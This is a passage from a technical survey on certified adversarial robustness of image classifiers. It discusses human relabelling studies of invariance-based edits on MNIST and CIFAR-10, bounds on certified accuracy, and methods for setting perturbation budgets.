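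Each edit also had fewer than six raters on average, since 40 people judged 50 edits each, giving 2,000 judgements for at least 350 edits. If five people rate a digit that is equally likely to be read as the old label or the new one, there is a 19% chance that at least four choose the new label, enough to satisfy the 70% rule. A few borderline digits may therefore have been counted wrongly, but this could not produce new labels for 44 of 50 hand-edited digits.

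### How often networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues ran six networks on the successful edits. One was an ordinary undefended network. The others were defended:

- ℓ0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.
- ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", and Binary-ABS are two related designs.
- Two networks used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 2.

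In the table below, the "attack" columns give ordinary accuracy under attack, measured against the original labels. The "people" columns give agreement with the raters on successful edits. The ℓ0 attack could change up to 25 pixels.

| Network | ℓ0, attack | ℓ0, people | ℓ∞ 0.3, attack | ℓ∞ 0.3, people | ℓ∞ 0.4, attack | ℓ∞ 0.4, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
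| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Trained at ℓ2 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The "people" columns count only edits that changed the digit people read, so they don't measure overall accuracy. A network that always keeps the original label scores 0% in these columns, although it would be right on every edit they leave out. This selection also explains why most networks do worse at 0.3 than at 0.4. People read a new digit in every counted edit, but a network is less likely to change its output when the edit is smaller.

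The undefended network agrees with people most often at every budget. The two networks that best withstand ordinary attacks at 0.3 agree with people on none of the successful edits at that budget. But more robust networks do not always agree with people less often. ABS is slightly more robust than the ℓ2-trained network under the ℓ0 attack (43% against 40%), yet it agrees with people about twice as often (58% against 27%). The samples are also small. The undefended network's 33%, for example, is 7 of 21 digits.

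The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. The undefended network in the 2019 version matched people's labels on only 54% of the ℓ0 edits and none of the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3. ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network do slightly better than this network on the ℓ0 edits, and no defended network does worse on the ℓ∞ edits. The table alone is therefore weak evidence that defences cause the problem.

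In a better test, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network design at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and checked each version on the successful edits. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Training also reduced agreement on edits larger than the training budget, even though it did not protect against attacks of that size. The network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under attack at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on edits of 0.3 and above.

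The same pattern appeared in models trained with ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, as a stand-in for ℓ0. Raising the training budget from 5 to 15 increased accuracy under the 25-pixel attack from 41% to 65% but reduced the models' agreement with people on the ℓ0 edits.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial training reduced a classifier's agreement with people. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, they trained a network of Mądry's design on MNIST and tested it on the hand-made edits that Tramèr and colleagues had released. It agreed with people on 80.0% of the edits after ordinary training and on 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3. The test was not limited to successful edits, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

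### The certified network

Tramèr and colleagues ran Zhang's released network on all the edits at 0.4, including those that had not changed the label.

| Edits at ℓ∞ 0.4 | Number | New label according to people | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 100 | 37% | 63% |
| By hand | 50 | 88% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63% for the automated edits, without explaining the difference. On the hand-made edits, the network did about as well as random guessing among ten digits.

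On the automated edits, the certified network gave the original test label 96% of the time. A standard evaluation would record this as 96% accuracy, above the certified 87%. But people had relabelled 37 of the 100 digits, so a classifier that always gave the original label would agree with them on 63. The certified network gave a different label on only four edits, so it can have matched people on at most 4 of the 37 relabelled digits, or 11%. The undefended network matched them on 51%.

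The certificates make most of this failure predictable before anyone runs the network. As shown earlier, if a share c of inputs is certified and a share v can change label within the radius, at least c + v − 1 of the inputs have a certain error inside the ball. With c = 0.87 and v = 0.88,

0.87 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.75.

If the 50 hand-edited digits are representative, at least three quarters of the test digits therefore have a guaranteed error inside the certified ball. The ball around each of these digits contains a picture that people read as something else, but the network provably gives it the original label.

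The companion bound, c − v, is negative here, so these figures do not guarantee that the network is correct throughout the ball for even one digit.

Zhang and colleagues' proof is still valid. The experiment refutes only premise 2, the assumption that the true label is constant inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the mathematics is sound. They call their result a "break" of the defence, but it breaks only the claim of 87% robust accuracy.

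Each further gain in certified accuracy at 0.4 raises the minimum number of errors. If a network had 100% certified accuracy at this radius, at least 88% of digits would have a guaranteed error inside the ball.

The same calculation gives a milder result at 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues made standard for MNIST. Zhang and colleagues' networks have a certified accuracy of about 93% there, and hand editing changed the label of 26% of digits, so at least 19% of digits would be certain to have an error inside the ball. At most 67% are certain to be correct throughout the ball, and probably fewer, because a more skilful editor might change more labels.

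### How much the small samples matter

The sample needs to be representative only for estimating how often premise 2 fails, and 50 digits give a rough estimate. At radius 0.4, the 95% confidence interval for v is about 76% to 94%, accounting for sampling error alone. The minimum share of digits with a guaranteed error is then between 63% and 81%. At radius 0.3, if the 26% also comes from 50 digits, the minimum is between 9% and 33%.

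One person made all the edits and wanted them to succeed. This matters less than in most experiments, because other people judged the results and a poor editor would only make v too low.

The dataset is a more serious limitation. Digits consist of a few strokes on an empty background, and a budget of 0.4 is nearly half the brightness range. The experiment shows that 0.4 is too large for most MNIST digits and 0.3 for a substantial minority, but it can't be used to estimate ε*(x) for photographs or for much smaller budgets. Even within MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. They warn that one radius may not suit the whole dataset, and suspect that defences with very high reported robustness rely on peculiarities of MNIST.

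### Training against both kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues tried to weaken overly robust features by training networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly, then adds an ℓ∞ change of up to ε. For each training digit, they sampled ten rotations and shifts, ran a 40-step attack on each, and trained on the most damaging result.

This made training at large budgets harder, as they had expected. Their own search also moves digits towards rotated and shifted copies of other digits, so robustness at a large ε now required the networks to give some pictures a label that people would reject. Training at budgets of 0.25 and above converged only when the budget started at 0.2 and rose in steps of 0.05. Accuracy under the combined attack fell as ε grew, so an evaluator can treat a low score as a possible sign that the budget is too large.

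Networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often on the successful edits at 0.4 than networks trained without them. But those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network, so augmentation reduced the excessive invariance but did not remove it.

Rauter and colleagues instead added invariance-based examples to the training data. They generated 500 edits with Tramèr's search and compared the algorithm's label for each with the most common answer from ten people. They concluded that the algorithm does not determine the labels correctly. This is unsurprising, because the search changes which digit people read in only some cases, so always assigning the original label or always assigning the new one mislabels some of the edits.

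The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered digits, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, and how often it agrees with people on the hand-made edits.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Hand-made edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then edits with algorithm labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then edits with algorithm labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
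| Ordinary, then edits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then edits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the edits with the algorithm's labels made the classifier much worse. With human labels, training on the edits after adversarial training recovered some agreement with people but lost much of the protection against ordinary attacks. Training on ordinary adversarial examples and the edits together gave the best compromise, with 79% accuracy under attack and 71% agreement on the hand-made edits. Each figure is lower than the best result from training for that kind of example alone.

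The choice of network depends on what share of the altered inputs it will face are invariance-based. If that share is ψ, the jointly trained network scores 0.71ψ + 0.79(1 − ψ). Rauter and colleagues calculate that it beats the other networks when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Below that range, the adversarially trained network is better, and above it, the ordinary one is.

The joint training was unstable, and the network scored higher on both measures after 923 iterations (87% and 76%) than at the end. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early, but using the test results to choose when to stop would overstate the benefit. They also acknowledge that their evidence is limited to 500 edits from one algorithm, one network design and one dataset. They tested accuracy under attack, not certificates, so it is unknown whether joint training would leave a network with useful certified radii.

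Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) had earlier reported a gain on both kinds of error in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*. They added a term to the training objective that pulls altered and natural pictures of the same class together in the network's internal representation. On MNIST, they report that accuracy on invariance-based edits made with Tramèr's search rose from 85.67% to 87.80%, while accuracy under a one-step ordinary attack stayed near 99%. They call the results preliminary.

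The gain is hard to interpret because they do not report asking people to relabel the edits. If the original label counted as correct, a higher score could mean the network had become more invariant. If the new label counted, many of the edits may still have looked like the original digit. Rauter and colleagues' later results show how much the choice of labels can matter.

### Tests on other datasets

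Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on a newer certified network, although such work may exist. The closest later experiment is in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024), which tested adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

They generated the edits with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, they steered the picture towards a chosen class while keeping it close to the original photograph. The edited photograph should belong to the new class but differ little from the original in ℓ2 distance. They took 10,000 training pictures from each dataset and made two edits per picture for each of the ten classes, or 200,000 edits per dataset.

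Networks with ordinary training usually gave the edited pictures their intended labels. Adversarially trained networks did this much less often and tended to keep the original label, and the tendency grew with the training budget. They were also more likely to misclassify unaltered training pictures that had a close edit in another class. This fits the earlier argument that a large ball around one picture can contain pictures from another class.

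On SVHN, adversarial training collapsed at ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and above. Many images edited to show a different class were at a distance of about 1 from their originals, so a budget of 0.5 covers half that distance, the same geometry as the midpoint limit. Yeats and colleagues hypothesize that the altered training images may have become too ambiguous to learn from.

The main weakness is that no people checked the labels. Yeats and colleagues relied on ordinary networks to confirm that the edits belonged to their new classes, but changes that mean nothing to a person can easily make such networks misclassify an image. The researchers found by inspection that the method sometimes failed on SVHN. Their results support the direction of Tramèr's finding on photographs but do not show how often a true label changes within a given radius.

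*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a more extreme form of invariance in networks trained on natural images. Its search algorithm follows a path from one picture to another that people would find completely different, while the network's confidence in its original answer stays nearly constant. Adversarially trained networks had large regions of nearly constant confidence, extending well beyond their training budgets. The paths leave the ball, so they do not contradict any certificate, but they suggest that excessive invariance also occurs beyond handwritten digits.

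## Natural images and the 8/255 budget

The MNIST result depended on a budget of 0.4, nearly half the range from black to white. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, one thirteenth as large. Differences between photographs and digits could also change the result in either direction. Texture, shading and background give people more clues than a few pen strokes do, but a small picture of a cat can look much like a small picture of a dog. Yeats and colleagues edited photographs but used only networks to check the labels, so the question still needs a study that asks people what they see in altered photographs.

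### People relabel 2,629 attacked photographs

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tries to explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255 had stalled near 71%, when accuracy on unaltered pictures was close to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained more than 200 networks of different sizes. The best had 366 million parameters and learned from 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under the four attacks that RobustBench uses, it classified 73.71% correctly, about three points above the previous record.

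The network failed on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the altered version of each picture, marked their confidence as low or high, and also labelled the original. A fourth rater, GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts pictures, labelled only the altered versions. In the table, "correct" means matching the original test label.

| Rater | Correct on the 2,629 altered pictures | Accuracy on all 10,000, if the rest are readable |
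|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | about 1,675 (64%) | 90.46% |
| GPT-4 | 1,160 (44%) | 85.31% |
| The attacked network | 0 | 73.71% |

The last column counts the 7,371 pictures that the network got right as correct for each rater too, although nobody relabelled them. These figures measure how often the original class is still visible in pictures made to fool one network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figures do not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool people.

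The average rater missed the original label on about 954 altered pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues classed only 727 as invalid. They accepted a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did with high confidence. A single low-confidence match was not enough, because raters with low confidence were often right and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

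The researchers divided the invalid pictures into two kinds. In 39% of them, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The researchers describe these as clear depictions of that class, such as a cat that had become a bird or a horse that had become a dog. They call the others ambiguous because no object is clearly visible. The table converts these counts to shares of the whole test set.

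| Group | Pictures | Share of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network fails under attack | 2,629 | 26.3% |
| Of these, still valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Of these, invalid | 727 | 7.3% |
| Invalid, and people see the network's class | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Invalid, other | about 443 | 4.4% |

An ambiguous picture has no label, so it does not count towards ε*(x). The 284 pictures do count, and they are evidence that ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for about 2.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures.

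Bartoldson and colleagues note that the classes were much clearer before the attack, so an engineer could not have found the fragile images by looking for ones that were already hard to read. The engineer could not have predicted this fragility from the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes either.

### How reliable the 2.8% is

Some of the 284 pictures may not belong in the count. Two of the three raters were enough for a majority, whereas the 70% rule in the MNIST study would have required all three. The raters also worked in the group that built the network, and three people are too few to estimate how a larger panel would vote on a borderline picture.

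The attack may not have caused every disagreement. The network misclassified 632 test pictures before anyone altered them, and accuracy under attack counts those as failures too. If a test label was wrong, people and the network could agree on another class even without an attack.

The labels people gave the original pictures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they matched the test label on about 89% of the originals and disagreed with it on roughly 300. People would then disagree with the label on about 3% of the whole test set without any attack, and the attack would add between six and seven percentage points.

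Other features of the study also make 2.8% too low. The study counted a picture as ambiguous if people agreed on a new class but the network chose a different one. More importantly, the attacks searched for changes that fool a network, and found changes that fool people only incidentally. Hand editing was the most effective way to change labels on MNIST, and nobody tried it on these photographs.

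The 7,371 pictures that the network got right leave a larger gap. The network kept its original answer throughout the attacks on them, so the researchers had no failures to inspect. But a picture with a different true label may lie within 8/255 of any of these originals, and if the network gives it the original's label, that is an invariance-based error. The researchers could not have found such an error with their method of collecting pictures.

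The number also depends on which network the attack targets. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that altered pictures fool people more easily if the attacked network was robustly trained. In a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when people had little time to look. If a network resists meaningless noise, the attacker has to make changes that resemble another object. As networks improve, attacks on them may therefore expose more fragile pictures.

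### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues connect the invalid pictures to a limit that they found by another route. They fitted their networks' loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow without limit, only E remains. They estimate E at 0.48 for synthetic training pictures of perfect quality. They convert loss to accuracy with a fitted straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives 89.8%. This is close to the average person's 90.46%, and they attribute the limit to invalid pictures.

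The agreement could be partly a coincidence. Their other formula, which fits networks trained on data of any quality, gives an E of 0.52, and the same line converts that to 86.8%. Both numbers are extrapolations well beyond the 74% that their best network reached. E also includes anything that this type of network and training cannot learn, whether or not a label has changed. The human figure would also have been different if the researchers had attacked another network.

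If both estimates are right, a classifier that always agrees with people could still score up to 97.2% by the original labels at 8/255, so 90% is not the maximum. It has to give up the original label only on the 2.8% of test pictures where people see another class. On ambiguous pictures, which have no right answer, it can keep the original label without contradicting people.

### An error for a certified network only

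After the attack, people read the horse as a dog, and the attacked network also outputs "dog". This counts as a failure on the leaderboard because the test label is "horse", but if people are right, the network has classified the altered picture correctly. The picture is not an invariance-based example for that network, because the network's answer changed when people's did.

Suppose a different network classifies the original horse correctly and has a certificate at 8/255 for that image. The altered picture lies inside the certified ball, so this network must also label it "horse". People see a dog, so the picture is an invariance-based adversarial example for this network.

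The same reasoning applies to any of the 284 pictures. The choice of attacked network affected which pictures the researchers found, but ε*(x) depends on the photograph, not the network, so a label change found with one network counts against certificates for every network.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their own network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network then no longer loses points for giving the same label as people. This does not protect a certified network, which in operation would still be certified to give the same label throughout the ball around the original horse picture.

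Training can also reward the wrong answer. In preliminary work, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training turned the horse into something that looked like a dog or a blend of the two, but the training objective still rewarded the model for answering "horse". They did not count how often this happens.

### Larger changes

The evidence at 16/255 on ImageNet comes from researchers looking at their own pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained networks so that the loss is nearly linear around each training picture, which makes strong attacks easier to find during training. They tested three kinds of robust network on 1,000 photographs. The last column gives the share of attacks that made the network output a class chosen at random from the other 999.

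| Budget | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Random class reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With denoising layers | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Near-linear loss | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With denoising layers | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | Near-linear loss | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

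At 4/255, an attacker could cause an error but could rarely choose which wrong class the model predicted. At 16/255, the attacker could target almost any class and succeed about four times in ten. Qin and colleagues inspected the altered images, which seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes laid over the original object. The researchers suspected that the budget was too large for the task.

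Their stated reason is that the changes were no longer imperceptible, but a visible change does not necessarily alter the true label. A photograph of a dog with traces of a teapot over it may still be a photograph of a dog. Nobody relabelled the pictures, so the experiment does not show how many true labels changed. It does undermine the old justification for 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues' remark that people see such changes as small noise at most. That remark fairly described attacks on an ordinary network, but the same budget produced recognisable shapes when used against a robust one.

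The same difference may explain a conflict on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found unreadable pictures at 8/255, about a quarter of the 30/255 at which Bouniot and colleagues expected people to lose the class. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an exceptionally robust network and checked 2,629 pictures individually, so they were far more likely to find pictures that small perturbations make unreadable. A limit that suits a typical picture can be several times too large for some others.

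Bouniot and colleagues score a network by averaging its accuracy under attack over every budget up to their limit of 16/255 or 30/255, so that it cannot gain by specialising in one budget. The score counts the original label as correct at every budget. Near the upper limit, where they expect people to no longer recognise the class, a network therefore raises its score by keeping a label that people would reject.

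Bartoldson and colleagues cite the study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as evidence that small ℓ2 changes can make people misclassify high-resolution ImageNet photographs, even with extra time to look. Their summary doesn't give the size of these changes, so we can't use it to tell which certified radii are too large. Jacobsen and colleagues turned a tennis ball into a strawberry with a change of ℓ2 length 23.2, so ε*(x) is at most 23.2 for that photograph. A more careful edit might need a smaller change.

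### What networks can certify in 2026

The strongest ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10 depend on the radius. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network, AD-CERT, with help from a second network, the teacher. The teacher had ordinary adversarial training and resists attacks well, but a verifier could prove almost nothing about it. In their test, the verifier certified none of the teacher's first ten images within 1,000 seconds. AD-CERT learns to match the teacher's probabilities even on attacked images, while a second term in the objective keeps AD-CERT's interval bounds narrow.

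At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison, 65.08%. At 8/255 it reaches 35.84%, behind the 40.39% of SortNet, a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind most current language models, with Lipschitz-certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

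In ℓ2 distance, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its HyCAS network reaches 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. These results beat every method in the paper's comparison, but methods outside that comparison may do better. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) acknowledges that methods using diffusion models still lead on ImageNet, although they run 9 to 12 times more slowly than the paper's method.

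| Dataset and distance | Radius | Certified accuracy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 65.08% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 40.39% | SortNet |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 44.3% | HyCAS |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 32.7% | HyCAS |

Certified accuracy in ℓ∞ distance has improved slowly since 2018, when Wong and colleagues' cascades reached 63.59% at 2/255 and 29.05% at 8/255. (Their guarantee was weaker, because a cascade may pass a nearby image to a different network from the one that certified the original.) At 2/255, accuracy on unaltered images has risen from 64.07% to 79.21%, a larger gain than in certified accuracy.

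Changed labels are not what holds these scores down. For AD-CERT at 8/255, the 10,000 test pictures divide as follows:

- It misclassifies 46.3% before any attack.
- It classifies another 17.0% correctly until an attack succeeds.
- For 0.9%, the attacks fail but the verifier finds no proof.
- It has a certificate for the remaining 35.8%.

The known label changes set a limit of 97.2%, far above all of these results. On MNIST at 0.3, by contrast, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 93.98% is high enough that the known label changes guarantee errors, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' networks.

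### Typical photographs

At 8/255, SortNet has c = 0.404, and the relabelled pictures suggest that v is at least 0.028. These sum to far less than 1, so the earlier bounds do not imply that any certified picture has an error in its ball. If SortNet were certified on all 284 fragile pictures, they would make up 7% of its certificates. The true overlap is probably smaller, because a much more accurate network failed on all of them.

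This is better than the MNIST result, but it doesn't show that the other 93% are safe. SortNet's certified pictures are presumably the easier ones, and most of them are probably among the 7,371 that Bartoldson and colleagues never relabelled because a strong network succeeded on them. A direct test would have someone try to alter the certified pictures within 8/255 so that their true labels change.

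None of these studies tested people at 2/255, so the case for premise 2 depends on the size of the change. Each colour value moves by at most two brightness steps, and the ℓ2 length of the change is at most 0.43. The ℓ2 budget of 36/255 is smaller still, about 0.14. Changes this small probably alter few labels in a ten-class task, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

On CIFAR-10, any ℓ∞ change within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the fragile pictures also have an ε*(x) of at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. The HyCAS certificates at 0.75 are below this limit, but an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.0 contains every change within 8/255, including the 284 that led people to choose a new class.

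HyCAS reportedly has a certified accuracy of 12.5% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, and 8.52% with σ = 0.25. That radius is larger than smoothing can usually certify at either noise level. With σ = 0.25, smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies to reach it, so the 8.52% figure must either rest on a different kind of certificate or be wrong.

On ImageNet, a radius of 1.5 is small if the change is spread over the whole picture, because it moves each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about one brightness step. A change of 16/255 in every value has a length of 24.3, about 16 times the certified radius, and the strawberry edit was nearly as long. For a photograph of one large object, the changes covered by current ImageNet certificates are probably much too small to change the correct label.

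### Fragile inputs

The conclusion is different when the label depends on a small part of the picture. An ℓ2 radius of 1.5 allows a change of 0.1 to every value in an 8 × 8 patch of colour pixels. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.75 allows the same change to a 4 × 4 patch. Such patches can hold a distant bird or the marking that separates two similar species, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many closely related species. Average figures do not measure how many test pictures depend on details this small.

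Medical scans have the same problem. The HyCAS paper reports a certified accuracy on chest X-rays of 61.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.0. If an X-ray has one brightness value per pixel, a radius of 0.5 is enough to erase a 15 × 15 pixel patch that is 8/255 brighter than its surroundings, and a radius of 1.0 is enough to erase a 31 × 31 patch. Whether that removes a finding depends on the disease and the image resolution, and a radiologist would have to judge it.

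The task can also change while the picture stays the same. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend smoothing to models that take a picture and a written prompt and answer in text. They add noise to the picture, keep the prompt fixed and use a second language model as a judge to group answers that mean the same thing. The most common meaning becomes the output. They also correct for the judge's error rate, e. With two possible meanings, if q is the lower bound on the share of answers that the judge assigns to the winning meaning, the lower bound on the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.944.

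The correction deals with errors in grouping the answers. It doesn't address whether the right answer stays the same across the ball, which depends on the prompt. For a photograph of a ship, the answer to "What kind of vehicle is this?" may stay the same after a large change to the image, but repainting a few pixels can change the answer to "What number is painted on the hull?" One photograph therefore has a different ε*(x) for each question, and a radius that is safe for the first can be far too large for the second.

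## Other ways to set the perturbation budget

Most evaluations use a single radius for a whole dataset, measured in pixel values, even though inputs and tasks differ. An engineer can shrink that radius until few labels change within it, let it vary between inputs, use a different distance measure, or replace the ball with a set of known changes such as rotations. Each option requires a different assumption about true labels, and only some come with a proof.

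### A low percentile of ε*(x)

The smallest departure from current practice is to keep a common radius but derive it from people's judgements:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the system will face.
2. For each input, have editors and search algorithms look for the smallest change that makes a panel agree on a new label, and record its size.
3. Choose a radius below almost all the recorded sizes, for example at their 1st percentile.
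4. Certify the classifier at that radius with any existing method.

The sample has to be fairly large. The smallest of n recorded sizes falls below the true 1st percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. An engineer who sets the radius just below the smallest of 299 sizes can therefore be 95% confident that, within that radius, the same search would change the labels of at most 1% of all inputs. Lowering that share to 0.1% takes 2,995 inputs.

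Suppose a study of CIFAR-10 arrived at a budget of 2/255 this way. AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 65.08% at that radius, so by the earlier bound c − v it would be right throughout the ball for at least 64% of pictures. The larger standard budgets appear to fail the 1% test, since hand editing changed the labels of 26% of MNIST digits at 0.3 and people saw a new class in about 2.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255.

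The main objection is that a better editor might find smaller changes that alter the label, as the hand edits on MNIST showed. An engineer can reduce this risk by using several editors, continuing until extra effort stops lowering the percentile, and then dividing the radius by a safety factor. An undiscovered label change within the radius is then less likely but still possible, and the 95% confidence covers only sampling error.

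A low percentile also gives most inputs a smaller radius than their labels would allow. If the radius is based on the most fragile 1% of images, it is smaller than it needs to be for the other 99%.

### Radii that vary by input

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that an image's contrast largely determines how much it can change before it looks like something else. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN examples, high-contrast images kept their appearance at budgets where low-contrast ones did not. An ℓ∞ change of half the contrast between a stroke and its background can erase the stroke, by moving both to the same value. That is a change of 0.1 for a contrast of 0.2, and 0.5 for a contrast of 1. Addepalli and colleagues call the link between contrast and budget a hypothesis, and their evidence for photographs is a set of sample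 images rather than a rating study.

Some training methods adapt the perturbation size to each picture. Friendly adversarial training stops each attack once the network has misclassified the picture a set number of times, so pictures near the decision boundary receive weaker attacks. In a comparison by Addepalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, ordinary adversarial training gave 64.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 26.7% under attack at the same budget. Friendly adversarial training gave 75.3% and 22.9%.

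That tradeoff is good for many uses, but the method weakens the attack where the network changes its answer, which may not be where people change theirs. If a network is too invariant and keeps answering "frog" while the picture turns into a deer, the attack continues at full strength and training reinforces the mistake. These methods also produce no certificate, though an engineer can certify the finished network separately.

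Certification needs no new mathematics when the budget varies by input. If R(x) is the certified radius and ε(x) is the radius within which the true label is thought to stay the same, the system can report the smaller of the two. Finding ε(x) is difficult in operation, when nobody knows the input's label.

Suppose a rating study supports a radius of 4/255 for cats and 12/255 for lorries. The system could use the radius for the class it predicts, but if it misclassified a cat as a lorry, it would claim robustness at 12/255 instead of 4/255. Using the smallest radius of any class is safe, but all classes then share one radius again. A compromise is to use the smallest radius among the classes with a high enough predicted probability, although this fails when the classifier is confidently wrong.

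Contrast avoids the circularity because a program can measure it without a label. If contrast means the standard deviation of the pixel values, an ℓ∞ change of ε can alter it by at most ε. An attacker who wants a larger radius can therefore raise the contrast only slightly, and the system can subtract ε from the measured contrast before looking up the radius. But people would still have to establish which radius goes with which contrast, and a single value for the whole picture can mislead. For example, a medical scan with bright bones and dark lungs has high contrast even if its label depends on a faint lesion.

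### Radii that depend on the class

A certificate normally guarantees that the output will not change to any other class. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, require this guarantee only for harmful changes. Their cost matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class the network might output instead. For malware detection, the entry for a malicious program classified as benign would be 1, and the entry for a benign program classified as malicious would be 0.

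The method computes a lower bound on the true class's score minus the score of each costly class that holds for every ℓ∞ change within the budget. If none of these bounds is negative, the input has a cost-sensitive certificate. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows as the bounds fall, with larger weights for costlier mistakes.

For example, suppose the verifier fails on 20 of the 100 malicious programs in a test set and 300 of the 900 benign ones. The overall robust error is 32%, but the cost-sensitive error is 20% because it counts only the malicious programs. Zhang and Evans report that their training substantially reduced cost-sensitive error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little effect on ordinary accuracy. They had to invent the cost matrices because neither dataset has an obvious security use.

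They designed the matrix to reflect harm, but it could also help with premise 2. An ordinary certificate at 8/255 requires a network to answer "horse" even for an altered picture that people see as a dog. If the engineer sets the cost of horse-to-dog changes to zero, the certificate can still rule out "lorry" and "ship" while allowing the network to answer "dog" when the picture shows one. The certified claim is then "this is not a vehicle" rather than "this is a horse", which is weaker but more likely to be true across the ball.

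One objection is that this gives up protection where classes are close, so an attacker may also get a "dog" answer for a picture that everyone still sees as a horse. That loss is acceptable when the confusion does little harm, but the method doesn't solve the problem when close classes are also harmful to confuse, as with benign and malignant lesions. The certificate then has to protect against the harmful confusion, even though a small edit may truly change the label.

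The matrix's rows refer to true classes, which the system doesn't know at run time. If it outputs "benign", it cannot use the row for benign programs to conclude that no certificate is needed, because the input may be a malicious program that someone has already altered. It should instead check that no program within the budget would receive the output "malicious".

### Radii that depend on direction

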